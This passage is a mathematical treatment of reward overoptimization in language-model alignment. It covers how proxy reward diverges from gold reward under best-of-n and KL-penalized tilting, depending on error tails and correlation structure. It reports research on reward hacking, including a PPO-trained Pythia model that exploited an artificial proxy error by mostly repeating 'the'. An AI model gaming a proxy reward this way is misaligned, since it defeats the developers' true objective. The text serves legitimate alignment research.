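Averaging over prompts doesn't produce a peak either. Under best-of-n, the gain in gold reward on each prompt is a constant times the same expected maximum, and under tilting it is a constant times λ. Some of these constants may be negative, but the average gain is still a single constant times an increasing function.

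El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that for normal gold reward and independent normal error, the correlation between gold and proxy reward among the top-scoring responses goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though very slowly. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 overall but about 0.25 within the top 0.1% of responses. It drops because the top proxy scores span a narrow range while the remainder W keeps its full spread. Yet those responses have an average gold reward of 2.4. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the result to correlated error and call this case benign. A developer who sees the correlation weaken among high scorers therefore cannot conclude that gold reward is about to fall.

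### The lemma and what it rules out

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues prove that the line is straight when the error is independent, a result they call regressional Goodhart. They assume that gold reward is normal. If the error is also normal, the line is exact. If the error has any other density but stays within δ of its mean, the line holds up to a term that shrinks faster than Var(X) as δ goes to 0.

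The second case needs a short calculation. Shift both averages to 0. At score u, an error of x means a gold reward of u − x, which has density f(u − x). For small x this density is about f(u) − x f′(u), and averaging u − x with these weights gives

m(u) ≈ u + Var(X) f′(u)/f(u).

For a normal density, f′(u)/f(u) = −u/Var(V), so m(u) ≈ u(1 − Var(X)/Var(V)). This agrees with bu when the error is small.

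The approximation is meant for a fixed score and a shrinking error, and it can be poor when the score is high and the error doesn't shrink. For example, if gold reward has variance 1 and the error is uniform between −1 and 1, then b = 0.75 and the line gives 3.75 at u = 5. This is too low, because the error is at most 1 and gold reward must therefore be at least 4. The exact average is 4.23.

Gao and colleagues infer from their declining curves that either the noise violates the lemma's assumptions or some other mechanism is at work. A sharper inference is possible because independent normal error rules out a decline for any distribution of gold reward. The argument for this combines standard results and is not in their paper. At score u, the density of gold reward v is proportional to its reference density times exp(−(u − v)²/(2 Var(X))). Only the factor exp(uv/Var(X)) alters the shape of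 this density as u changes, so raising u tilts the distribution of V. By the covariance rule for tilts, the slope of m is Var(V | U = u)/Var(X), which is never negative.

If the rewards are not jointly Gaussian, m(u) can be a curve instead of a straight line. For example, if gold reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the error is normal with variance 1, then m(u) = 1/(1 + exp(½ − u)), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1.

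Geneticists have the same problem when they pick the largest of many noisy effect estimates. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes their use of Tweedie's formula, which in the present notation is

m(u) = u + Var(X) × (slope of ln p at u),

where p is the density of proxy scores and the error has mean 0. The formula needs no gold labels at all, only the error variance and the scores. It also needs the error to be normal and independent of gold reward, which the scores alone cannot establish.

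A decline becomes possible if gold reward is normal but the independent error is not. The same argument then gives m(u) a slope of 1 − Var(X | U = u)/Var(V), so m falls wherever the variance of the error among responses with the same score exceeds the overall variance of gold reward. This cannot happen if the error always stays within one gold standard deviation of its mean.

Larger errors can make gold reward decline, even when they are rare. In an invented example, gold reward is standard normal and the proxy is exact for 99% of responses but adds 4 to a random 1%. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.93. Under best-of-n, gold reward rises to about 1.6 near n = 30, falls to about 1.0 near n = 250 and returns to about 1.5 by n = 1,000. It then grows without limit, as the theory for light-tailed error predicts. Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this limiting result for selection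 above a score threshold, assuming that the error is independent, that its tail is thinner than any exponential and that gold reward has no upper bound. They present it as a generalization of one consequence of the lemma. Such theorems describe the limit, so they don't rule out a decline before it.

### Negative correlation

When the error is correlated with gold reward but the two are still jointly Gaussian, the slope becomes

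b = (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

Majka and El-Mhamdi derive this slope for selection above a high threshold and assume that gold reward has a larger variance than the error. This assumption keeps the numerator positive whatever their covariance. Without it, b can be negative. For example, if Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and Cov(V, X) = −1.5, then Var(U) = 2 and b = −0.5/2 = −0.25. Best-of-1,000 then raises the proxy by 4.58 and lowers gold reward by 1.15. The loss starts at n = 2 and grows with each additional sample, so optimizing the proxy never helps, which does not match the measured curves.

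A milder negative covariance leaves b positive and can raise it. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that gold reward at a given proxy score may then be higher. At a fixed n, however, gold reward can be lower. With Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 0.25, moving the covariance from 0 to −0.25 raises b from 0.8 to 1. It also narrows the spread of proxy scores, so the best of 1,000 scores is lower, and the gold gain drops from 2.90 to 2.81.

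### Linear rewards on Gaussian features

Giving the proxy many features to misjudge does not produce a decline if the rewards are still jointly Gaussian. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) analyses a model of this kind. Each response to a prompt is a vector of features, normally distributed under the reference policy. Gold reward is a weighted sum of the features in a small subspace. The proxy has the right weights in that subspace but also gives weight to features outside it, which have no bearing on quality.

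Both rewards are weighted sums of the same Gaussian vector, so they are jointly Gaussian in any number of dimensions, and m(u) is again a line. The paper finds that best-of-n loses a constant share of the best possible gain,

1 − 1/√(1 + Var(X)/Var(V)),

where X is the contribution of the irrelevant features. With equal variances the share is 29%, the difference between 3.24 and 2.29. Gold reward still grows roughly like √(2 log n).

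The stated model allows any covariance between the relevant and irrelevant parts, but the proof adds their variances, which is correct only if the two are uncorrelated under the reference policy. Suppose the irrelevant feature is length and longer answers tend to be worse, with the variances and covariance of the example above. At n = 1,000, the printed formula gives a gold gain of 1.45, but the true result is a loss of 1.15. In general, the gain is the correlation between proxy and gold reward times the best possible gain, which still cannot rise and then fall.

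The experiments in the same paper show declines that the Gaussian model cannot produce. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an open reward model, best-of-n accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On hard reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues describe the theory as a simplified abstraction meant to show the benefit of their pessimistic selection rule, which lowers the scores of unusual responses. In the theory, that rule outperforms best-of-n even though best-of-n keeps improving as n grows.

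### Four ways to get a decline

| Departure from the model | Assumption it breaks | Source of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| m(u) bends downwards | U and V are jointly Gaussian | The very highest scorers are worse than merely high scorers |
| Error is independent but not Gaussian | The error is normal | Large errors supply the top scores, most severely with heavy tails |
| Error variance differs between groups of responses | One Gaussian describes all responses | The group with noisier scores supplies the top scores |
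| The policy leaves the reference distribution | Selection depends on the score alone | Responses at a given score are no longer those that m(u) averages over |

The first row covers any curve that falls at some point, and the next two rows cover specific ways this can happen. The case in the last row can occur even if m(u) is a straight line. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which correlates with quality only because informative answers are longer. Best-of-n picks long answers that the reference policy wrote, and these are still more informative on average, but a trained policy can learn to make its answers longer without adding information.

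All of these departures can occur even when proxy and gold reward are highly correlated. If both are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 1 − E₀[(U − V)²]/2. Suppose the proxy is off by 6 standard deviations on one response in a thousand and exact on the rest. The correlation is then 1 − 0.001 × 36/2 = 0.982. If those responses also have the highest proxy scores, best-of-1,000 returns one of them 63% of the time. Correlation weights responses by how often the reference policy produces them, so it can stay high even when the proxy is badly wrong on the rare responses that strong selection mostly returns.

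Checking that each reward looks normal on its own doesn't rule out a decline either. Let the proxy reward U be standard normal, and let the gold reward V equal U when U is between −3 and 3 and −U otherwise. By symmetry, V is also standard normal, and its correlation with U is 0.94. But the two are not jointly Gaussian, and the gold reward of best-of-n rises to 1.82 near n = 50, then falls to −1.77 at n = 1,000.

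For thick-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule that the selected fraction of responses should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. At ρ = 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, comparable to best-of-7. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict for Gaussian error, because no amount of selection does harm at either correlation.

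The correlation between proxy and true reward can break down when a policy leaves the reference distribution. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and looks for the worst one. The correlation places no constraint on the true reward of actions that the reference policy never takes. A language model gives nearly every response some probability, but it may be tiny. If a set of responses has reference probability e⁻²⁰ and the proxy overrates each of them by 1,000 standard deviations, the correlation is still 0.999. Best-of-n would need hundreds of millions of samples to find one of these responses, whereas a trained policy could put all its probability on the set at a KL divergence of 20 nats.

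## How the tail of the error decides between growth, plateau and collapse

When proxy and gold reward are jointly Gaussian and positively correlated, gold reward grows for as long as the proxy does. Other kinds of error can stop or undo that growth, even when they are independent of gold reward. Under very strong optimization, the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa and colleagues prove six theorems on this question in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The first three cover what a small KL divergence allows, the fourth covers the KL-penalized optimum, and the last two cover a simpler kind of optimization that keeps only the responses that score above a given proxy value.

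### High proxy reward at almost no divergence

Theorem 1 says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, some policy has a mean proxy reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen positive amount. The proof moves a little probability far out into the tail. Shift the scores so that their mean is 0, and let F̄(t) be the probability that a score exceeds t. Pick a constant c, raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and shrink the rest to 1 − c/t, leaving relative probabilities within each part unchanged. This moves a mass of c/t − F̄(t) from scores that average below 0 to scores above t, so the mean rises by at least

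t (c/t − F̄(t)) = c − t F̄(t).

The last term vanishes as t grows, because the mean is finite. The KL divergence is at most

(c/t) ln(1/F̄(t)).

For a heavy tail, ln(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to 0 while the gain stays at c or more. For an exponential tail, the logarithm is proportional to t, and the KL divergence levels off at a positive value. For a Gaussian tail, the logarithm grows like t², so the KL divergence rises with t.

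For example, if scores follow a Pareto distribution and exceed u with probability u⁻², scores above t average 2t. With c = 10, the gain is therefore close to 20 instead of 10.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, before | Probability above t, after | Proxy gain | KL (nats) | Largest change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 19.8 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 20.0 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
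| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 20.0 | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | 20.0 | 0.00015 | 0.017 |

The last column assumes that gold reward is standard normal under the reference policy. No policy can then change mean gold reward by more than √(2KL), however gold reward and error depend on each other. More generally, by Theorem 2, the mean of a light-tailed quantity cannot rise far when the divergence is small. Together, the two theorems describe policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward but gold reward no better than the reference policy's, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Gold reward returns to its baseline, and if its lower tail is also light, it cannot fall appreciably below the baseline at such a small divergence.

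Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. Because a reward model scores the finished text, one can multiply the probability of each whole response by a factor that depends only on its score, then compute the next-token probabilities that generate the new distribution. A model with a limited context has finitely many possible responses, so its scores are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues still treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over its range.

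These theorems prove that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the KL-penalized objective has no maximum at any penalty, because the total weight E₀[exp(λU)] is infinite. Many different policies then have very high objective values. Some stay close to the reference policy, while others diverge far from it and may have high gold reward. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both proxy reward and divergence without limit, which leaves room for gold reward to improve.

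They are more pessimistic about training that caps the divergence or adjusts the penalty to hold it at a target. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. To exploit larger errors at the same divergence, the policy must do so less often or give up some quality. Once most of the proxy reward comes from the errors, the lost quality matters less to the total. The argument is informal, and they present its conclusion only as likely.

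A small experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model using PPO with a KL target. A reward model served as the gold reward, and the proxy was that reward plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the" than usual. Later it mostly repeated the word, and proxy reward passed a billion. So training can find such a policy when the error is this easy to exploit. But the error here is not independent of quality, since text that mostly repeats one word is presumably worse than the model's initial output.

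The Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio, ln E₀[(π/π₀)²], would penalize the construction more heavily. It is about 4.6 nats in all four rows of the table, even as the KL divergence goes to 0. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a cap on Rényi divergence limits the rise in proxy reward for tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−u^θ) for some positive θ. This includes many heavy tails but not power laws. The paper also shows that the best-of-n proxy score grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). Best-of-n never multiplies a response's probability by more than n, so it can make the large shifts in the table only if n is correspondingly large. These theorems bound the proxy reward but leave open what happens to gold reward. Guarantees for learning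 algorithms have a similar gap. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### What a very high score implies

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a threshold and ask for the mean gold reward of responses whose proxy reward is at least t. Suppose the error is independent of gold reward, and let F̄_X(x) be the probability that it exceeds x. A response with gold reward v passes the threshold if its error is at least t − v. Compared with a response whose gold reward is 0, its chance of passing is higher by a factor of

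F̄_X(t − v) / F̄_X(t).

The table gives this factor for one extra unit of gold reward.

| Error distribution | t = 10 | t = 100 | Mean gold reward as t grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 15,000 | about 10⁴³ | Rises to its upper limit, or without bound |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | Levels off |
| Pareto, exceeding x with probability x⁻² | 1.23 | 1.02 | Returns to the reference mean |

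As normally distributed error grows, each extra unit becomes so improbable that a very high score almost has to come partly from high gold reward. With Pareto error, an error of 100 is only slightly less likely than an error of 99, so a very high score gives almost no information about gold reward.

Theorem 6 covers the first row. If gold reward has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the factor for one unit grows without limit, then so does mean gold reward. Theorem 5 covers the third row under stricter conditions. Gold reward must have a finite mean, and the error must be subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a large sum, one of them usually accounts for most of it. The tail of gold reward must also be thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t. Otherwise the highest scores could come from excellent responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that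 when both quantities follow power laws, the correlation between proxy and gold reward among the top scorers approaches 1 if gold reward has the thicker tail, and eventually becomes negative if the error does.

Gui and colleagues, in *Whether or Where?*, prove the corresponding result for best-of-n with bounded gold reward. Let r be the rate at which the log density of the error falls per unit of error far out in the tail. As n grows, mean gold reward approaches its mean under the reference distribution with each gold reward v weighted by exp(rv). Normal error has infinite r, so mean gold reward approaches the maximum. Exponential error has a finite r, so mean gold reward plateaus above the baseline. Power-law and log-normal errors have r = 0, which makes the weights equal, so mean gold reward returns to its reference value.

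The theorem helps settle a question El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. For gold reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 with log-normal error, their numerical calculations, whose reliability they doubted, suggested a rise, a fall and a second, higher rise. By the theorem, gold reward returns to its reference mean of one half, so any second rise must eventually reverse.

These limits can lie far beyond practical sample sizes. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512 with Student-t errors, whose tails are power laws with exponent ν. For ν between 2.5 and 6, gold reward rose and then fell at all six levels of correlation they tried. For ν = 30, it was still rising at n = 512, although it must also eventually return to the baseline. The relevant term shrinks like n^(−1/ν), which at n = 512 is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30.

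Kwa and colleagues ran similar simulations up to n = 65,536, usually with gold reward varying twice as much as error. With normally distributed error, gold reward never declined. With log-normal or Student-t error, it peaked at n between about 100 and 1,000 in five cases out of six, and at a much larger n in the sixth. With Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, gold reward never rose noticeably above the baseline.

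### Exponential error and the meaning of "light-tailed"

With exponential error the plateau has a simple formula. Let gold reward be normal with mean 0 and variance σ², and let the error be independent with density r exp(−rx) for positive x. At proxy score u, the density of gold reward v is proportional to

exp(−v²/(2σ²)) × exp(−r(u − v)), for v below u.

The factor exp(−ru) is the same for every v, so we can drop it. What remains is exp(rv) times the original normal density, which is a normal density with mean rσ², cut off at u. As u grows, the cutoff stops mattering, and m(u) rises towards r times the variance of gold reward.

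With r = σ = 1, m(u) is 0.20 at u = 1, 0.71 at u = 2, 0.94 at u = 3 and 0.996 at u = 4. The true reward under best-of-n is within 0.01 of the plateau by n = 100. Each further tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 to the best proxy score, and almost all of that is error.

The plateau is higher when the error is smaller. The standard deviation of the error is 1/r, so if it is half the standard deviation of gold reward, the plateau is 2 gold standard deviations above the mean. If it is a tenth, the plateau is 10 gold standard deviations above the mean, which no feasible number of samples would get near. The measured curve would then look much like the curve in the Gaussian model, which grows without limit.

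When gold reward has a maximum, the curve can become exactly flat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for gold reward uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with exponential error. At r = 10, the top 10% of responses by proxy score have a mean gold reward of 0.90, and so do the top 0.001%. Once the proxy threshold is above 1, a response can pass only if its error is positive. When an exponential error exceeds a given level, the average excess is the same whatever the level, so stricter selection adds no information about gold reward.

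Exponential tilting reaches the same plateau. The tilted gold reward has mean λσ², but the tilt exists only when λ is below r. As λ approaches r, proxy reward and divergence both go to infinity, while gold reward approaches rσ². When λ is at least r, the penalized objective has no maximum.

This contradicts Theorem 4 as worded, under which light-tailed, independent error lets gold reward grow without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if exp(sx) F̄(x) goes to infinity for every positive s. For exponential error this product goes to 0 whenever s is below r, so the error counts as light-tailed. Yet mean gold reward at the optimum is below rσ² at every penalty for which the optimum exists.

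The theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that the error's exponential moments are finite at every λ, which doesn't hold for exponential error. Theorem 6 doesn't need this assumption, because its condition on the tail ratio already excludes exponential error.

### A rare, bounded error

Independent normal error never makes m(u) fall. Gui and colleagues extend this result to any independent error with a log-concave density, such as exponential error. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards. Error that isn't log-concave need not be heavy-tailed, although they equate the two. Rare, bounded errors can also make m(u) fall, as in the earlier example of a bonus of 4 for 1% of responses. A larger and rarer bonus makes the decline longer and deeper.

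Suppose gold reward is again standard normal, but the proxy adds a bonus of 10 to one in a thousand responses, chosen at random. The correlation between proxy and gold reward is 0.95. The table compares best-of-n with an exponential tilt at the same KL divergence. The example and its numbers are not from the literature.

| n | KL (nats) | Chance that the winner has the bonus | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, tilt at the same KL |
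|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.63 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3,000 | 7.01 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

At n = 100, the pool usually contains no response with the bonus, so best-of-n returns the best of 100 accurately scored responses. At n = 3,000, the pool contains about three responses with the bonus, and one of them almost always wins, so the gold reward is roughly that of the best of three. As n increases further, the gold reward grows as it did originally, but as if there were a thousandth as many samples, and it passes its earlier peak only when n exceeds 50,000. Theorem 6 correctly predicts unlimited growth in this example, but a developer who increased n from 100 to 3,000 would lose more than half of the gain achieved at n = 100.

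Experiments at small n would not reveal the problem. Gui and colleagues show that if two proxies have the same m at every quantile except in the top share δ of responses, their best-of-n gold rewards differ by at most nδ times the range of gold reward. Here δ is about 0.001, so at n = 30 the bonus can change gold reward by at most about 3% of its range.

Exponential tilting never lowers gold reward in this example. The error is independent of gold reward, so the tilt factorizes and mean gold reward equals λ. But gold reward rises slowly at first, because most of the divergence goes into selecting for the bonus. At λ = 0.69, half of the responses have the bonus, and selecting for it accounts for 2.8 of the 3.0 nats of divergence. Best-of-n therefore still has higher gold reward than tilting at n = 1,000, although its gold reward is well into its decline by then.

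### When the error depends on gold reward

Most of these results assume independence. Without it, exponential tilting multiplies the reference density of gold reward at v by

exp(λv) × E₀[exp(λX) | V = v].

The second factor is constant only if the error is equally exploitable at every level of quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives this factor for a reward that mixes true acceptability with a spurious component. It also gives a two-point example in which optimization lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

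Gold reward can collapse even when the error has a thin tail, if the error varies more among bad responses than among good ones. Suppose gold reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the error is normal with mean 0 in both groups, but has variance 4 for bad responses and 1 for good ones. The second factor, the mean of exp(λ × error), is exp(2λ²) for bad responses and exp(λ²/2) for good ones, so the log odds of a good response are λ − 1.5λ². Mean gold reward rises from 0.50 at λ = 0 to 0.54 at λ = 1/3, returns to 0.50 at λ = 2/3, and falls to 0.02 at λ = 2. The difference in gold reward adds λ to the log odds and the difference in variance subtracts 1.5λ², so the variance term dominates under strong optimization.

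Gui and colleagues prove a corresponding result for best-of-n. If the error at each gold reward is normally distributed, and its variance is largest at one gold value, then the gold reward of the selected response approaches that value as n grows, whether the value is high or low. They also simulated six settings in which the error variance was highest for the worst responses, and gold reward had clearly declined by n = 512 in four of them. The largest decline was 1.9 standard deviations of gold reward, which made best-of-n worse than random selection. In one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

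Kwa and colleagues give a related counterexample in a footnote. Gold reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when gold reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, mean gold reward goes to 1, not to 0 as they state. The highest scores come from samples with gold reward between −1 and 1, but within that range the error is normal and independent of gold reward, so stricter selection favours gold reward near 1. The example still supports their point that an unbiased, light-tailed error can keep gold reward from growing without limit.

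El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where gold reward v goes to minus infinity even though the error has mean 0 and the same variance at every value of v. Gold reward is at most 0, and worse responses are exponentially rarer. The error has a power-law tail that is slightly thicker for worse responses. Its density falls like x^−5 at v = 0, and the exponent approaches −4 as v becomes very negative. So a developer cannot rule out unlimited harm by checking that the proxy is unbiased and equally noisy at every level of quality. However, the harm grows very slowly. By a rough calculation that is not in their paper, the most common gold reward at a very high proxy score u is about 1 − √(ln u), which is −2.7 at a score of a million and −4.3 at a score of a trillion.

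Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where gold reward falls to its minimum, which they call strong Goodhart. They use "weak" for cases where gold reward stays below some level short of its maximum. In the example, gold reward is exponential with mean 1, the error has a power-law density x^(−b), and large errors occur mostly when gold reward is small. Among responses with a proxy score above m, mean gold reward is approximately (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error. As m grows, this mean falls below the baseline of 1 and approaches 0.

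They emphasize the surprising result that gold reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This result depends on measuring optimization by the score threshold m. The share of responses that score above m is approximately (η/m)^(b−1), the same as their mean gold reward, so the top 1% of responses have a mean gold reward of about 0.01 whatever the value of b. With a lighter tail, a given threshold selects a smaller share of responses. If a developer chooses the number of samples instead of a score threshold, the thickness of the tail makes almost no difference here, and gold reward falls entirely because large errors are linked to low quality.

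## Models in which gold reward rises and then falls

Heavy-tailed errors, rare large errors and noisier scores for bad responses can all make m(u), the average gold reward at proxy score u, fall as u rises. They don't explain why the curves Gao and colleagues measured follow d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, because deriving those formulas requires a specific form of m(u).

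### Curves that reproduce the fitted formulas

The two derivations that follow are illustrations and do not come from the literature. Suppose proxy scores are standard normal under the reference policy and

m(u) = au − bu².

Tilting with strength λ shifts the scores to a mean of λ and leaves their variance at 1. The average of u² is then λ² + 1, so mean gold reward is aλ − b(λ² + 1). Its value at λ = 0 is −b, so the gain is aλ − bλ². Since λ = √2·d for Gaussian scores,

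gain = √2·a·d − 2b·d² = d(α − βd), with α = √2·a and β = 2b.

The match is exact, and gold reward peaks when the mean score reaches a/(2b), where m(u) itself peaks.

Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to best-of-n, which it matches very closely but not exactly. Tilting with a = 0.707 and b = 0.1 gives the earlier invented example, in which α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | d | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, tilt at the same d | d(0.995 − 0.186d) |
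|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.29 |

Best-of-n does slightly better than the tilt because it narrows the spread of scores, so fewer land far from the peak of m(u).

For the logarithmic formula, let m(u) = u(a − b log|u|), which averages 0 under the reference policy. Once the tilted scores are large compared with their spread, the gain is close to m(λ). Substituting λ = √2·d gives

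gain ≈ d(α − β log d), with α = √2·(a − 0.35b) and β = √2·b.

For α = 1 and β = 0.4, the exact gain is 0.12 below the formula at 1 nat, 0.05 below at 4 nats and 0.02 below at 20 nats. Near the origin, the exact gain has a slope of 0.99, so a smooth tilting model can follow the logarithmic formula at moderate divergence without having the formula's infinite slope at d = 0.

But a single proxy has only one m(u). With Gaussian scores and a quadratic m(u), best-of-n and exact tilting follow almost the same curve, which peaks at about 7 nats for best-of-n and 6 for tilting. Gao and colleagues found different formulas for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and much larger divergences for reinforcement learning, so either their trained policies were not tilts or the scores were far from Gaussian.

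Other theory explains parts of the shape. Aouad and colleagues derive a curve that rises in proportion to d and then levels off instead of falling. Gao and colleagues also point to a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which produced very similar curves in toy environments. In that model, the proxy omits some features that people care about, and the loss is unbounded under certain conditions.

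### Whether α measures noise and β measures unfamiliarity

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to noise, and β mostly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. We can test this explanation in the quadratic model. If we add independent Gaussian noise to the proxy, and ρ is the correlation between the noisy and clean scores, then tilting by the noisy score to distance d raises the mean clean score by only ρ√2·d. The new gold reward curve is therefore the old one with d replaced by ρd, so α becomes ρα and β becomes ρ²β.

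Noise thus lowers both coefficients, β more than α. The height of the peak, α²/(4β), does not change, but the divergence at which it occurs grows by a factor of 1/ρ². With ρ² = ½, the example still peaks at 1.25, but at 12.5 nats instead of 6.25. In the measured curves, larger proxies reach higher peaks. In this model, less noise cannot produce a higher peak, so the larger proxies must have a better-shaped m(u). This supports the view that β reflects something other than noise, although noise also changes β in this model.

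The interpretation of α is weaker. Before plotting, Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores to best predict the gold model's soft preferences. For a proxy whose only error is Gaussian noise, and when score differences are modest, this rescaling makes average gold reward change by about as much as the proxy score. If the soft labels and the plotted gold scores used the same scale, such noise should have caused little difference between the two slopes.

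In the logarithmic formula, α also depends on the unit of divergence, because it equals the gain at d = 1, where the logarithm is 0. Gao and colleagues could use one α for all proxy sizes under reinforcement learning, so the fitted curves cross at 1 nat. Suppose two proxies have α = 1 in nats, with β = 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second. In bits, the same curves have α = 0.89 and 0.86. An α that is constant across proxies only in nats cannot by itself measure noise.

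In best-of-n, responses "outside the training distribution" can only be rare within it, because the training pairs came from the same kind of policy. The 90,000 training comparisons contain 180,000 responses. Half of best-of-1,000 winners come from the top 0.07%, which corresponds to about 125 of those responses. For best-of-60,000, the equivalent top fraction contains about two. With so little data there, errors among the top scorers are plausible. But a positive β doesn't prove that scarce data causes the decline, since unbiased noise that is larger for bad responses also produces one.

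### A solvable model with a mistaken judge

Halder and Pehlevan analyse a model in which true reward falls because the judge gives the highest score to a wrong answer. Each question is a vector of Gaussian features, and a linear rule, the teacher, determines its true numerical answer. A learner starts with a Gaussian prior over linear rules and updates it on noisy examples by Bayes' rule, so its answers to a new question follow a normal distribution. When the numbers of features and examples are both large, simple formulas give the mean and variance of this distribution. In the simplest case, the mean is the true answer pulled towards 0 by the prior, and the variance is the label noise plus the learner's remaining uncertainty.

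The judge scores each answer by minus its squared distance from a target set by the judge's own linear rule, which need not match the teacher's. The sampler draws n answers and returns one of them with probability proportional to exp(λU). Halder and Pehlevan use a temperature T = 1/λ. At T = 0 the sampler is best-of-n, and for large n at fixed λ it approaches exponential tilting.

Measure positions from the learner's mean answer. Let the true answer be at e and the judge's target at j, and let s² be the variance of the answers. Without selection, the mean squared error is e² + s². Write q = 2λs² and C = 2ej + s². For weak selection, with q well below 1, the first terms of their expansion are

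error ≈ e² + s² − q(1 − 1/n) C + q²(1 − 1/n)(1 − 2/n)(C + j²).

If C is positive, selection helps at first. C is negative when the judge's target is far enough from the mean on the opposite side to the truth, and then selection does harm from the start. The last term is 0 at n = 2 and, for positive C, grows with n and works against the improvement. Treating n as continuous, the two terms together give the lowest error at

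n = (4/3) / (1 − C/(3q(C + j²))),

provided the denominator is positive. Otherwise, more samples always help.

For unlimited samples there is an exact expression, which follows from standard Gaussian algebra. Tilting moves the mean a fraction p = q/(1 + q) of the way to the judge's target and shrinks the variance to (1 − p)s². Therefore

error = e² + s² − Cp + j²p².

The error is lowest at p = C/(2j²) if that value lies between 0 and 1. For example, let s = 1 and e = 0.5. If the judge's target is between −0.5 and 1, stronger tilting always reduces the error, so the judge can be moderately wrong without causing a decline. If the target is below −1, any tilting increases the error. For targets above 1 or between −1 and −0.5, the error falls and then rises as tilting gets stronger. The table shows the case j = 2.

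| λ | KL (nats) | Error from the judge's target | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 3.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 2.19 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 0.12 | 1.83 |

Under best-of-n, true error also falls and then rises. Numerical integration gives a true error of 0.68 at n = 2, 0.65 at n = 3, 0.73 at n = 4 and 1.23 at n = 10. The error approaches 2.25 as n grows. The best answers are 1.5 away from the judge's target, so their proxy score is −2.25. Almost all answers with higher proxy scores overshoot the truth, which gives m(u) a single peak.

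The loss in this model is bounded because the error cannot exceed the squared distance between target and truth once the policy has reached the target. The model therefore reproduces the rise and fall but does not match the fitted formula d(α − βd) at large d, where the formula falls without limit.

Halder and Pehlevan also derive an optimal temperature from the expansion. With unlimited samples, this temperature corresponds to q = C/(2(C + j²)), which is 0.21 in the example, compared with an exact optimum of 0.6. The formula gives a finite optimum even for a perfect judge, although the exact error then keeps falling as λ grows. They restrict the formula to weak selection, so it is reliable only when the resulting q is small.

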